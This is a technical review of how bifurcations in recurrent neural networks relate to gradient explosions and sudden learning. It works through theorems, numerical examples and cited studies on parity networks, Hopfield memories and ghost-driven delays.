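A degenerate flip bifurcation occurs when an eigenvalue reaches −1 and infinitely many 2-cycles fill the neighbourhood of the fixed point. With h = 1 and a_R = −1, the unit replaces each z between 0 and 1 with 1 − z, so 0.3 becomes 0.7 and then 0.3 again. Slightly beyond the bifurcation, the swings around the fixed point grow until the state crosses the border. If a_L = 0.5 and a_R = −1.01, the unit ends up alternating between about 1.00 and −0.01. This 2-cycle has a large amplitude from the start, whereas the one in a tanh unit grows from zero amplitude. But a state that begins 0.01 away from the fixed point needs almost 400 steps to reach the border, so a loss measured on short trials would hardly change.

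### Theorem 1 and diverging gradients

By Theorem 1, when a stable fixed point or cycle undergoes a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, the norm of the loss gradient tends to infinity as the parameter approaches the critical value. This holds for every starting state in the basin of attraction.

The proof starts from the equation for a fixed point, z* = F(z*, θ). Differentiating both sides gives

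dz*/dθ = J · dz*/dθ + ∂⁺z*/∂θ, and therefore dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂⁺z*/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point and ∂⁺ again denotes the immediate effect of the parameter in a single step. Inverting I − J involves dividing by its determinant, which reaches zero when an eigenvalue of J reaches 1. The sensitivity of the fixed point then diverges, and the loss gradient diverges with it. For a cycle, the product of the Jacobians at its points replaces J. The last step of the proof extends the result to the whole basin. Every state in the basin eventually follows the attractor through the same linear regions, where it has the same Jacobians, so its sensitivity converges to that of the attractor.

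For the single unit with h = 1, the fixed point is 1/(1 − a_R) and its sensitivity to a_R is 1/(1 − a_R)². This sensitivity is 4 at a_R = 0.5, 100 at 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. The sensitivity of the tanh unit's fixed point also diverges at a saddle-node bifurcation because it too involves dividing by one minus the slope, but the fixed point itself remains finite.

The theorem describes a long-run limit, which Eisenmann and colleagues write explicitly as a limit over time in their conference slides. In a 50-step trial that starts at zero, the unit's state reaches 50 at a_R = 1 and about 1,164 at a_R = 1.1. Its sensitivity at a_R = 1 is 1,225. The state changes steeply, but the loss on such a trial does not jump at the bifurcation.

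In long trials, the squared error also tends to infinity as a_R approaches 1, so gradient descent with very small steps would turn back before reaching the bifurcation. Crossing it requires a larger step, a noisy gradient, or trials too short to reveal the state's long-run behavior. The theorem explains why the loss is so high and steep near the bifurcation, but not why training reaches it.

### Theorem 2 and vanishing gradients

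Theorem 2 states that when a stable fixed point or cycle undergoes a border-collision bifurcation, the loss gradient tends to zero for every starting state in the basin. The proof uses the other factor in the same formula for dz*/dθ, the immediate effect of the parameter. At the collision, the state of one unit is zero. The weights on connections leaving that unit multiply this zero, so changing them has no immediate effect and the product is zero.

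In the single unit, the right-hand fixed point reaches the border when h = 0. Its sensitivity to a_R, h/(1 − a_R)², falls to zero there, but its sensitivity to h is 1/(1 − a_R). With a_R = 0.5, this equals 2 both before and at the collision.

The appendix therefore proves less than the theorem states. The theorem covers A, W and h, but the calculation covers only the weights in A and W that multiply the state of the unit at the border. The gradient with respect to the other parameters need not vanish. If changing a parameter moves a fixed point across a border at non-zero speed, the fixed point must be sensitive to that parameter. For a cycle, the proof also includes only the point at the border, although the other points contribute to the gradient.

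According to Corollary 1, a degenerate flip of a fixed point always coincides with a border collision of a 2-cycle, so the gradient vanishes there too. For networks with two units, the proof gives the parameter values at which each event occurs, and they are the same. It also includes an argument that this holds in larger networks.

In the single-unit example, the coincidence in the first half of the corollary holds, but the vanishing gradient in the second half does not. At a_R = −1 and h = 1, the widest of the 2-cycles runs between 0 and 1, so it touches the border. The fixed point lies at 1/2, and its sensitivity to a_R is 1/4. Just beyond the flip, with a_L = 0.5, the two points of the new cycle have sensitivities to a_R of about 0.33 and 0.67. Only the sensitivity to a_L is close to zero.

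A vanishing gradient means the loss is flat, so it would not by itself produce a loss jump. In the appendix, Eisenmann and colleagues explain that the outcome of a border collision depends on the dynamics before and after it. In one scenario, a stable fixed point or cycle loses its stability as it crosses the border. Nearby states then separate exponentially, so gradients explode just after the bifurcation and the loss becomes very steep.

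The last row of the earlier table shows a similar effect when the fixed point disappears. With a_L = 2 and h = −0.01, a unit that starts at zero reaches −10.2 after ten steps, and its sensitivity to h reaches 1,023. Just before the collision this sensitivity was only 2, so the approaching bifurcation can't be detected from the gradient. In the row with a_L = −1.5, the fixed point also becomes unstable, but the state settles into a stable 2-cycle close by, so the gradient does not keep growing and the loss changes continuously. Whether a border collision causes a jump therefore depends on where the state goes afterwards, not just on whether the old fixed point becomes unstable.

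### The search for fixed points and cycles

Solving for a fixed point is easy once its region is known, but the number of regions doubles with each added unit. A cycle of k points can pass through a different region at each step, so there are about 2ᴹᵏ combinations to consider. The algorithm of Eisenmann and colleagues, SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points), avoids trying them all. For each length k, starting with fixed points at k = 1, it proceeds as follows:

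1. Pick k regions at random, one for each point of the cycle. This sets the k matrices D.
2. Solve the linear equations for the cycle that would pass through those regions.
3. Compare the signs of the solution with the chosen regions. If they agree and the cycle is new, record it.
4. If they disagree, the cycle is virtual. Move to the regions in which its points actually lie and return to step 2. After a set number of attempts, start again from step 1.

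A two-unit network illustrates the restart. Each unit keeps half of its previous state, the first excites the second with weight 1, the second inhibits the first with weight −0.5, and the biases are 1 and −1. The search starts from the guess that both states are negative, but the solution is (2, −2), which contradicts the guess. The search then moves to the region where the first state is positive and the second negative, and obtains (2, 2). Next, it moves to the region where both are positive, and obtains (4/3, 2/3). These signs match the region, so this is a true fixed point. It is stable because its eigenvalues have an absolute value of 0.87.

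The search saves no work here because there are only four regions, but it saves a lot in larger cases. In tests with two units, the number of combinations SCYFI examined before it found a cycle grew roughly linearly with the cycle's length, whereas the number examined in an exhaustive search grows exponentially. To test larger networks, Eisenmann and colleagues built networks around a known fixed point and counted the regions SCYFI examined before reaching it. For networks with typical weights, this count grew roughly with the square of the number of units.

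Eisenmann and colleagues do not fully understand why the method is so fast. Theorem 3 in the conference version guarantees that the search takes at most linear time under certain conditions, for which ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ < 1. In such a network every update brings any two states closer together, so there is exactly one fixed point and there are no cycles. Trained networks are rarely like this. More than 95% of the 361 trained PLRNNs they examined had matrix norms between 1 and 3.

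Any fixed point or cycle that SCYFI finds is exact, but the search can miss some. The general guarantee that it finds them all relies on enough random starts to sample every region. With 2²⁰ regions, a 99% chance of sampling a particular region requires about 4.8 million starts. If the search finds an attractor at one update and misses it at the next, the attractor seems to have vanished, which can be mistaken for a bifurcation.

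Eisenmann and colleagues drew bifurcation curves by running SCYFI at every point of a fine grid over two parameters. A bifurcation lies between two neighbouring grid points if a fixed point or cycle exists, or is stable, at only one of them. The eigenvalues and positions of the fixed points and cycles also show the type of bifurcation. For a network with two units, the curves matched those they had derived by hand for 2-cycles and 3-cycles. Comparing successive training updates in the same way gives a bifurcation diagram of learning.

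*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) adapts the search to networks that follow a differential equation by replacing the fixed-point equation with its continuous-time equivalent. The search took less than 15 seconds on eight processor cores for networks with fewer than 40 latent states. This is fast for a single search after training, which is the usual purpose, but searching after each of 10,000 training updates would take about 42 hours at 15 seconds per search.

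### Jumps observed during training

Eisenmann and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration by training a network to reproduce a particular 16-cycle. They trained only two of its parameters so that they could plot the whole loss surface. They computed the loss and its gradient across the plane of these two parameters and added the bifurcation curves from SCYFI. The steep changes in the loss lay along these curves. In two training runs from different starting points, the loss jumped and the gradient norm rose suddenly as the parameters crossed a curve.

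This is strong evidence for this network, because the curves come from the attractors alone, not from the loss. But a close match is likely when the target is a long cycle, because the cycle requires a precise sequence of states, and the output changes at almost every step when a bifurcation destroys or replaces it. The loss would be much less sensitive to bifurcations in a task that only needs the sign of a state after a delay.

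The network fitted to the voltage of a rodent cortical neuron is a more realistic case. A neuron's spikes are much faster than the intervals between them, which makes the recording hard to reproduce. Each data point combined six voltage values from different times, and the network had six latent states to match. Between them was a hidden layer of 20 rectified units, so the update was

z(t) = A z(t−1) + W₁ φ(W₂ z(t−1) + h₂) + h₁.

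The network had 272 parameters, all trainable. Backpropagation through time computed the gradients, with sparse teacher forcing resetting the network's state from the data at intervals.

The 20 hidden units have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of signs. Most of these never occur, because 20 planes can divide a six-dimensional space into at most 60,460 regions. An exhaustive search for the 39-cycle that represented spiking would have to check about 10²³⁵ combinations of signs across its 39 points.

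The loss curve contained several steep jumps. Eisenmann and colleagues closely examined one stretch of it, where the network's states diverged to minus infinity and the network lost what it had learned. SCYFI identified the bifurcation there as a degenerate transcritical one, which agrees with Theorem 1. The result also shows that a network can reach such a bifurcation in practice, even though very small gradient steps would avoid it in the one-unit case.

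In this example, a bifurcation accompanied one large loss spike. Determining how often the two coincide would require also counting the bifurcations that left the loss unchanged and the jumps that occurred without a bifurcation. Ribeiro and colleagues had seen LSTMs pass through bifurcations without a matching jump in performance. The cortical-neuron network is consistent with their finding, because some bifurcations may cause jumps while most do not.

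### How far the results extend

The main limitation of Theorem 1 is its reliance on rectified units. A degenerate transcritical bifurcation requires a state that can grow to infinity, but the state of a tanh unit stays between −1 and 1, and standard LSTMs and GRUs also have bounded outputs. These networks therefore have no exact equivalent of the cortical-neuron network's catastrophic failure. However, the formula for dz*/dθ applies to any smooth network and gives a diverging sensitivity whenever an eigenvalue reaches 1.

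The theorems also cover only some bifurcations. They leave out, for example, the center bifurcation, in which a complex pair of eigenvalues reaches an absolute value of 1 and closed loops surround the fixed point. Eisenmann and colleagues expect this and other types, such as Hopf bifurcations, to affect gradients too, but have not proved it. The theorems apply only to starting states in the basin of the attractor that bifurcates, which fits Pascanu and colleagues' argument that the effect depends on the states the network visits.

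Eisenmann and colleagues state that the theorems also hold with inputs. This is straightforward for a constant input, which acts as an additional bias. For a changing input, they point out that one can always rewrite the network as a larger system without inputs. However, the larger system has a fixed point only if the input also stops changing, so the theorems are of little use for a network whose input is an irregular sequence such as text.

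SCYFI finds fixed points and cycles but not the separatrices between their basins, so it can miss the basin crossings that Pascanu and colleagues said cause large gradients. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) examines invariant manifolds, which are surfaces that trajectories never leave. In many networks, the separatrices are the invariant manifolds that lead into saddles.

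Generalized teacher forcing mixes states inferred from the data into the network's own states during training. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that this can prevent degenerate transcritical bifurcations, which might otherwise disrupt training.

But two further examples in their appendix suggest that bifurcations can also help training, because in each a bifurcation produced the type of attractor that the task required. In one, a PLRNN with nine latent states learned to reproduce a simulated spiking neuron. At a loss jump, a border-collision bifurcation changed its dynamics from a fixed point to a cycle, which regular spiking requires. In the other, a network with five units was learning a 2-cycle, and a degenerate flip replaced its fixed point with a 2-cycle. *Why Do Recurrent Neural Networks Suddenly Learn?* likewise links bifurcations to sudden gains in accuracy in networks trained on short-term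 memory tasks.

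## The view that new abilities arrive through bifurcations

*The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (Pollack, 1991) described a bifurcation as the moment when a network gains a new ability, three decades before the work of Eisenmann and colleagues.

### A parity network between epochs 84 and 85

Pollack trained his network to accept strings of 0s and 1s that contained an odd number of 1s. He used 13 strings of up to five symbols, seven to accept and six to reject. The network had 18 trainable weights and three logistic output units. Two of the units carried the state to the next step, and the third indicated whether to accept the string. The current state set the weights that the network applied to the next symbol, so the state and input were multiplied together.

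He had expected such a network to learn the exclusive-or of state and input and apply it at every symbol. But success on the training strings did not guarantee this. Training usually stopped once the output was above 0.8 for strings the network should accept and below 0.2 for strings it should reject. With errors of that size at each step, the state could still drift to a fixed point, and the network then gave all long strings the same answer.

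Pollack saved the weights after each of about 200 epochs and tested each saved network's long-run behaviour by giving it an unbroken run of 1s, which changes the parity at every step. Between epochs 60 and 80 the network became better at separating short strings. At epoch 84 its responses to a long run still converged to a single value, about 0.6. At epoch 85 they settled into an alternation between two values, one for odd counts and one for even. The two values were close at first but soon moved far enough apart for a threshold to separate them. Pollack called this "induction by phase transition". The network could not, even in principle, compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings until this change.

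He did not say which type of bifurcation it was, but a 2-cycle that grows out of a fixed point from almost zero amplitude is consistent with a flip bifurcation. The one-unit tanh network reproduces the effect if its recurrent weight w is negative and each time step represents one more 1 in the string. The state starts at 1 and changes sign at every step, so its sign gives the parity. The table shows the state's absolute value.

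| Weight w | After 5 steps | After 50 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.35 | 0.003 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0 |
| −1.1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After five steps, the separation between odd and even grows steadily from row to row. In the limit, there is no separation until w passes −1, and at −1.1 it is already 0.50. A network trained only on strings of up to five symbols is therefore unlikely to show a drop in loss at the bifurcation, even though its answers for very long strings change there from useless to correct. Pollack's diagram plots one network's responses, not its training error. It shows a bifurcation and the start of unlimited generalisation at the same epoch, but it does not show a sudden change in the training loss.

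### What an automaton requires of its network

The rule for parity is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol. It has two states, "odd" and "even". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues worked out what a network needs to behave like such a machine. They treated the network as several dynamical systems, one for each input symbol. This description is exact for their design, in which each symbol switches on its own matrix of recurrent weights.

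If a symbol leaves the automaton in the same state, the transition diagram has a loop at that state. If repeating a symbol leads through several states and back, the diagram has a cycle. In their experiments, the network represented a loop by a stable fixed point of the system for that symbol, and a cycle by a stable periodic orbit. A parity network of this kind has two stable fixed points for the input 0 and a stable 2-cycle for the input 1. Pollack's long run of 1s tests only for the 2-cycle.

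Tiňo and colleagues cite a proof by Casey that these attractors are necessary. If a network works in the presence of noise, even if the noise is only rounding error, every loop in the automaton implies an attracting set in the network's state space. A network that starts with one attractor per symbol therefore has to acquire more before it can implement an automaton with several loops for the same symbol.

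Tiňo and colleagues analysed how new fixed points appear in networks with two recurrent units. Under certain assumptions about the weights, the fixed points are the intersections of two curves in the plane of the two activations. As the weights change, the curves can touch and then cross, just as the tanh curve touches the diagonal in the one-unit network. The saddle-node is therefore the most typical bifurcation that creates a new fixed point.

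Another of Pollack's networks failed because it lacked an attractor. He trained larger versions, with three state units and 32 weights, on seven small languages that Tomita had used to test another learning method in 1982. The simplest language contains only strings of 1s. A correct automaton needs a "trap" state that records that a 0 has occurred, however many 1s follow. Pollack's network separated all the training strings, yet it accepted a 0 followed by a long run of 1s. The trap state has a loop for the symbol 1 and so needs its own attractor, but in this network the memory of the 0 faded. None of the training strings had more than six 1s after a 0, so keeping the memory for longer would not have reduced the training error.

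Tiňo and colleagues studied this kind of failure in detail. In networks that handle short strings correctly but fail on long ones, a region of state space at first acts as an automaton state, but gradually stops doing so as the same symbol repeats. The correct automaton can sometimes still be extracted from such a network. Extracting it is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the network may lack the attractors it needs to generalise to strings of any length.

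The correspondence between states and attractors also has limits. In Pollack's network for the seventh language, the number of states kept growing as he measured them more finely, and he estimated that the set of states had a fractal dimension of 1.4. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) point out that such networks can learn languages that no finite automaton recognises. Counting new fixed points would miss much of what a network has learned about these languages.

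### Sudden generalisation to strings of any length

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a standard network of 100 rectified units on parity. They trained it on every string of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 in all, using gradient descent on the squared error without momentum or regularisation. While the training loss fell, the loss on longer strings at first stayed the same, then dropped suddenly for all lengths at once. The trained network was accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

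To find out what had changed, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton at every epoch. They recorded the network's state after each training string and treated two states as one if the distance between them was below 1% of the standard deviation of the states. At first there were only a few distinct states, because the small initial weights kept the states for all strings close together. The number then grew until nearly every string had its own state, which amounts to memorising the training set. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led to a state that already existed, so the automaton was finite and determined the output for strings of any length. It had far more states than the two that parity needs, but the extra ones were redundant, and a standard algorithm reduced it to the two-state machine.

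Their explanation concerns pairs of strings. Suppose that two strings lead to nearby states and that the correct output is the same for both after every continuation. If the output is right for one of them, moving the other state closer also improves its output, because the output depends continuously on the state. Gradient descent therefore tends to pull the two together. Let u be the squared distance between the states and N the number of continuations in the training data. In a linear approximation, u changes over training time as

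du/dt = u(A − u) / (2Nτ_y), where A = u(0) − (Nτ_y/τ_h)·s.

Here 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y are the effective learning rates of the states and of the map from states to outputs, and s is the average squared difference between the outputs at the start, divided by u(0). The distance u settles at A if A is positive, and shrinks to zero if A is negative, so that the states merge. The full solution always leaves a positive distance between the states of two strings that require different outputs after some continuation. This agrees with the experiment, in which all 103,460 pairs that merged required the same outputs after every continuation.

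For pairs that agree, the condition for merging becomes roughly C < N·G^(n−m). Here C is an unknown constant, G (below 1) is the factor by which the initial network shrinks distances at each step, m is the length of the shorter string, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. With G = 0.5 and n = 0, the right-hand side is 8N for strings of three symbols and 256N for strings of eight. Long strings therefore merge more readily than short ones, and merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights. When van Rossem and Saxe varied both, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% across a sharp boundary.

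They call this boundary a phase transition, and the equation for u has the form of a transcritical bifurcation with A as its parameter. But time in that equation is training time, so the fixed points u = 0 and u = A are possible outcomes of learning rather than states in which the network can rest. The data and the initial weights determine A, so it stays constant throughout a training run and a network cannot cross the boundary as it learns. Crossing it requires training another network with different data or initial weights.

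The design also gives some evidence that the network's own dynamics bifurcate. The initial recurrent weights have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a 100 by 100 matrix of them stretches no vector by more than a factor of about 0.2. Each step of the untrained network brings any two states at least five times closer together. For a constant input of 1, it therefore has a single fixed point, which attracts every state. The final automaton keeps alternating between its two outputs while it receives 1s, which a network with one such fixed point cannot do. If the automaton describes the trained network correctly, at least one bifurcation must have occurred during training.

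The timing of any bifurcation is unknown. It may have coincided with the drop in the loss on long strings, or it may have come earlier, when the states were still spreading apart. The simultaneous drop at all lengths is compatible with a bifurcation, because strings of 50 and 500 ones also become separable at almost the same weight in the one-unit example. However, the merging of states resembles a cycle becoming attractive more than Pollack's fixed point losing its stability. To decide between these possibilities, one would have to follow the attractors for each input symbol from epoch to epoch. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar mergers with tanh units and with other, randomly generated automata. Their evidence for a sudden gain is therefore stronger than Pollack's, but their evidence for a bifurcation is indirect.

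### Orbits that noise keeps going

A network can also be trained to behave randomly. A hidden Markov model jumps at random between hidden states and emits outputs whose probabilities depend on the current state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained rectified networks to reproduce the output statistics of six such models. The simplest model has two hidden states and switches between them with a probability of 5% per step. In one state it emits the first of three possible outputs 99% of the time, and in the other it emits the third 99% of the time. The networks received only Gaussian noise as input, and the loss compared whole batches of generated and target sequences.

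Torre and colleagues found that, without input, the trained network's state converged to a single fixed point from every start they tried. With noise, it circulated along a closed orbit, rather than being pushed between separate stable fixed points, one for each hidden state, as one might expect. For the two-state model, this orbit had two slow regions, one for each typical output. The state stayed in a slow region for more than eight steps on average, until the noise carried it into a zone from which it moved quickly and almost deterministically to the other region.

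Two groups of three units started these transitions. When Torre and colleagues silenced a group, the state stayed in its current region. When they doubled its activity, the state overshot the region it was heading for. These interventions show how the trained network switches between regions, but not how training produced the mechanism.

Torre and colleagues followed networks with 150 units through training. Each network at first settled at a fixed point. It then passed through a short unstable phase, in which eigenvalues of the Jacobian crossed the stability boundary, and after that the noise-driven orbits appeared. The loss fell in two stages, which they call a double descent. In all six networks they analysed, one for each hidden Markov model, the sudden second drop coincided with the unstable phase.

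It is harder to say what kind of bifurcation this was, since the network has one stable fixed point without input both before and after. Part of the explanation lies in the architecture. The update is

h(t) = φ(W h(t−1) + W_in x(t)),

where φ is the rectifier, W holds the recurrent weights and x is the noise. There is no bias. Without input, doubling the state therefore doubles the next state. If some state other than zero were a fixed point, all its positive multiples would be fixed points too, and none of them could attract its neighbours. Zero is thus the only fixed point that can be stable, whatever the weights, and this design could never have formed a separate attractor for each hidden state in the absence of input. The unstable phase must have ended with the zero state becoming stable again, so the network crossed a stability boundary and later came back.

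The lasting change is in how the network responds to noise, and whether this counts as a bifurcation depends on whether the input is treated as part of the system. Specialists in random dynamical systems use the term "phenomenological bifurcation" for a qualitative change in the long-run distribution of states, for example from a single peak to a ring. The orbits would be an example. They also do not depend on a particular noise level, because in a network without biases, multiplying the noise by a constant scales the whole trajectory by the same constant. Training must therefore have produced the orbits, not the strength of the noise. (Torre and colleagues report that the radius of the orbit grows linearly with the variance of the noise, but their update rule implies that it grows linearly with the standard deviation.)

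### Memories that appear and disappear

The clearest evidence that bifurcations create abilities comes from a network that does not use gradient descent. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* sets out to resolve a conflict in the literature, in which most authors describe bifurcations as harmful to learning, while a theoretical argument from 1988 holds that memories cannot form without them. Its 81 neurons follow

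dx_i/dt = −x_i + g Σ_j F(ω_ij)F(x_j) + A·I_i(t),

dω_ij/dt = (−ω_ij + F(x_i)F(x_j)) / B,

where x_i is the state of neuron i, ω_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, I_i is the training input and F is a smooth sigmoid function. The second equation is a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when they are active together. The researchers presented six random patterns of +1s and −1s in turn, each for 12 time units, and repeated the sequence for 6,000 time units. To see what the network had learned at a given time, they froze the weights, switched off the input and examined the attractors.

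The first bifurcation follows almost directly from the equations. The zero state (every x_i = 0) is always a fixed point of the frozen network. With g = 0.3 and a slope of F at zero of 1.4, it is stable as long as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of F(ω_ij) is below 1/(0.3 × 1.4), or about 2.4. The random initial weights are at most 0.01 in size and give an eigenvalue of about 0.15, so the network starts with no memories. While the first pattern is on, the strong input (A = 30) holds each neuron near the sign that the pattern prescribes, and all the weights grow in line with the pattern. By a rough calculation with B = 300, the largest eigenvalue passes 2.4 after about seven time units. Because F is an odd function, the zero state then undergoes a pitchfork bifurcation, as in the one-unit network.

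Because of the same symmetry, later memories also appear in pairs, with one bifurcation creating both a pattern and its mirror image, in which all the signs are reversed. Unless the training set contains the mirror image, it is a spurious memory, an attractor that the network was not supposed to learn.

These pairs form one after another, much as networks that learn to discriminate cues acquire their strategies in stages. Memories can also disappear through bifurcations. The network sometimes lost a memory abruptly while still training on the same six patterns, and it lost others when the researchers switched to a second set. Machine-learning researchers usually reserve the term "catastrophic forgetting" for losses after a switch of task, but according to the study, the two kinds of loss belong together because the same bifurcations cause both. This also resolves the conflict the study started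 from, since bifurcations both build and destroy memories.

In a network that stores memories as attractors, bifurcations and abilities are linked almost by definition, because recalling a pattern means converging to its attractor. The study shows that this link holds in a high-dimensional network during learning. It cannot show that bifurcations cause loss drops, because the Hebbian rule does not minimise a task loss or compare the network's output with a target. Gradient descent changes the weights only in response to errors on trials of limited length. It might find solutions that need no new attractor, or have difficulty crossing a bifurcation that the Hebbian rule crosses easily.

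### From chaos to a steady output

The networks discussed so far begin with too few attractors. Large random networks with strong connections instead begin in a chaotic state, and learning has to suppress the chaos. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vaidya, 2026) derives the point at which this suppression occurs for a network of N tanh units with random recurrent couplings of strength g. A readout computes a weighted sum of the units' activity and feeds it back into the network. Learning changes only the readout weights, slowly and in proportion to the error, until the output matches a constant target.

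The calculation uses mean-field theory, which describes a very large network through one typical unit that receives random input with the right statistics. Let ŷ be the output divided by √N and u the variance of the typical unit's activity. At the transition, two conditions hold:

1 = g²·E[φ′(√u·z)²] and u = g²·E[φ(√u·z)²] + ŷ²,

where φ is tanh, φ′ is its slope, z is a standard normal variable and E denotes the average over z. By the first condition, small disturbances neither grow nor die out. A larger output sends stronger feedback to the units and pushes them into the flat parts of the tanh curve, which lowers their average squared slope until the condition holds. For g = 1.3, the first condition gives u ≈ 0.50. The first term on the right of the second condition is then about 0.46, which leaves 0.04 for ŷ² and so a critical output of about 0.2, the value that Vaidya reports. For g =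 1.5, the same conditions give about 0.43, so a more strongly chaotic network needs more feedback before it becomes stable. The critical output does not depend on the learning rate, although the time at which training reaches it does.

This is a bifurcation of the mean-field solution. In the theory, the fast fluctuations correspond to a particle moving in a potential well. The well becomes shallower as the output grows, and it disappears at the critical value, where its minimum merges with a neighbouring maximum.

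The theory gives no reason to expect a jump in the error at this point. The fluctuations shrink continuously to zero as the output approaches 0.2, and Vaidya assumes that the output rises steadily from zero to its target whenever learning succeeds. Because the target is constant, the error also falls steadily. If the target were 0.1, the average output would reach it before the transition, while the individual units were still chaotic. Their fluctuations would largely cancel in a readout that sums over many units, so the network could produce the required output without crossing the bifurcation.

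## The view that abrupt learning needs no bifurcation

The error of Vaidya's network falls steadily, so the network does not explain a sudden drop. Dinc and colleagues model abrupt learning directly, using one state variable and one trainable parameter. The model's loss stays high for many updates and then drops suddenly, although no fixed point appears, disappears or changes stability during training.

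### A ghost as a timer

At a slow point x* of ẋ = f(x), the speed has a local minimum. This requires J(x*)ᵀf(x*) = 0, where J is the Jacobian, so the speed along the direction of flow has no linear term. To lowest order, the motion follows

dκ/dt = γ + βκ²,

where κ is the position relative to the slow point, γ is the speed there, and β describes how steeply the speed rises on either side. Dinc and colleagues call the slow point a ghost if disturbances in all other directions die out. Nearby trajectories then funnel into one slow channel, and a single equation describes their passage however many units the network has. Rescaling κ leaves one parameter, r = γβ:

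dκ/dt = r + κ².

When r is negative, this system has a stable fixed point at −√(−r) and an unstable one at √(−r). They merge at r = 0 in a saddle-node bifurcation. When r is positive, there is no fixed point, and a state that starts at κ = 0 follows

κ(t) = √r · tan(√r · t), which reaches infinity at t* = π/(2√r).

In a real network other terms stop this growth, for example at another fixed point far away, but these terms barely affect the escape time. With r = 2.47 × 10⁻⁴, the escape time is 100. The state is at 0.016 when t = 50, at 0.10 when t = 90, at 1.0 when t = 99 and at 10 when t = 99.9. For most of the delay, the state behaves almost as if it were at a fixed point.

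The one-unit network with w = 2 contains such a channel when its bias b exceeds 0.533. The gap γ between its update curve and the line y = x is (b − 0.533)/2, and β is 1.41. At b = 0.6, this gives r ≈ 0.047 and an escape time of 7.2 steps. A unit that starts at the slow point does change sign on the eighth step. At b = 0.54, the formula gives about 22 steps, so a small change in the bias can triple the delay without creating an attractor.

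### The delayed-activation task

Dinc and colleagues trained r on a task that suits this mechanism. The state starts at κ = 0, and the output must be 0 until time T and 1 from T to 2T. The output is a sigmoid function of κ minus a threshold. If the sigmoid is very steep and the threshold very high, the output switches exactly at the escape time. With a threshold of 10, it would switch only 0.1 time units earlier. The loss is the squared error integrated over the trial, which here equals how long the output is wrong.

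| Value of r | Escape time | Loss | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above r* | Before T | T − π/(2√r) | π/(4r^(3/2)) |
| Between r*/4 and r* | Between T and 2T | π/(2√r) − T | −π/(4r^(3/2)) |
| Below r*/4 | After 2T, or never | T | 0 |

The loss is zero at r* = π²/(4T²), where the state escapes exactly at T. For T = 100, r* is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. This optimum is close to the bifurcation and moves closer as the delay gets longer, but it always lies on the side without fixed points.

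When r is below r*/4, the output stays at 0 for the whole trial. A small change in r makes no difference to the loss, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent does not change r. Dinc and colleagues call this region the "no-learning zone" and its upper edge the "point of no return". The zone includes every negative r and also positive values for which the state would escape if the trial lasted longer.

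### Why the loss falls abruptly

For r above r*, each update with learning rate α lowers r by απ/(4r^(3/2)), so the steps grow as r falls. In the continuous approximation, r^(5/2) falls at a constant rate of 5πα/8 per update. The table shows a run with T = 100 and α = 10⁻¹⁰ that starts at 10r*, as in one of the experiments.

| Update | r divided by r* | Escape time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 68 |
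| 1,000 | 6.6 | 39 | 61 |
| 1,400 | 3.8 | 51 | 49 |
| 1,500 | 2.4 | 65 | 35 |
| About 1,535 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The loss falls by 7 in the first 1,000 updates and by almost 50 in the last 135. Dinc and colleagues observed the drop at around update 1,500, which agrees with this estimate. Because r stays positive throughout the run, the network never has a fixed point. Training changes how long the state takes to pass the ghost, and this time changes faster and faster because it becomes more sensitive to r. A more distant start makes the plateau much longer. From 100r*, the same calculation gives about 487,000 updates.

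In the model, r is already on the positive side of the bifurcation when training begins. If r started negative, the model would have a fixed point, receive no gradient and never learn the task. The result therefore shows that a drop can happen without a bifurcation, but not how a network that starts with an attractor in the wrong place would get rid of it. The task also favours ghosts, because no input signals when to switch. The state has to leave its starting region by itself, and an attractor there would produce the wrong answer.

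### The critical learning rate

The gradient does not shrink as r approaches the optimum, r*. Its size just to either side of r* is 2T³/π², or about 203,000 for T = 100, and only its sign differs. With a fixed learning rate, r therefore keeps jumping back and forth across r*. At α = 10⁻¹⁰, each jump is about 8% of r*, which leaves a loss of up to about 4.

A larger learning rate can carry r from just above r* to the point of no return, a distance of ¾r*. Setting the step equal to this distance gives the critical learning rate:

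α* = ¾r* ÷ (2T³/π²) = (3π⁴/32) T⁻⁵.

For T = 100 this is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and learning failed above this value in the simulations. At exactly 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, a step from just above r* lands at 0.26r*, barely outside the no-learning zone. The gradient there is nearly eight times as steep, so the next step raises r to about 5.8r* and the loss rises to 58. At 10⁻⁹, the same first step lands at 0.18r*. The state would then take 236 time units to escape, but the trial ends at 200, so the loss is 100, the gradient is zero and training stops.

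In this last case r is still positive, so training has ended without a bifurcation. A step from just above r* crosses the bifurcation only if it is longer than r*, which requires a learning rate above about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. After such a step, a fixed point keeps the state below the threshold forever. The loss and gradient are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the network has acquired an attractor or has only become too slow for the trial. Unlike this network, the earlier unit with an unreachable target could cross its bifurcation back and forth, because the error still had a gradient on the far side.

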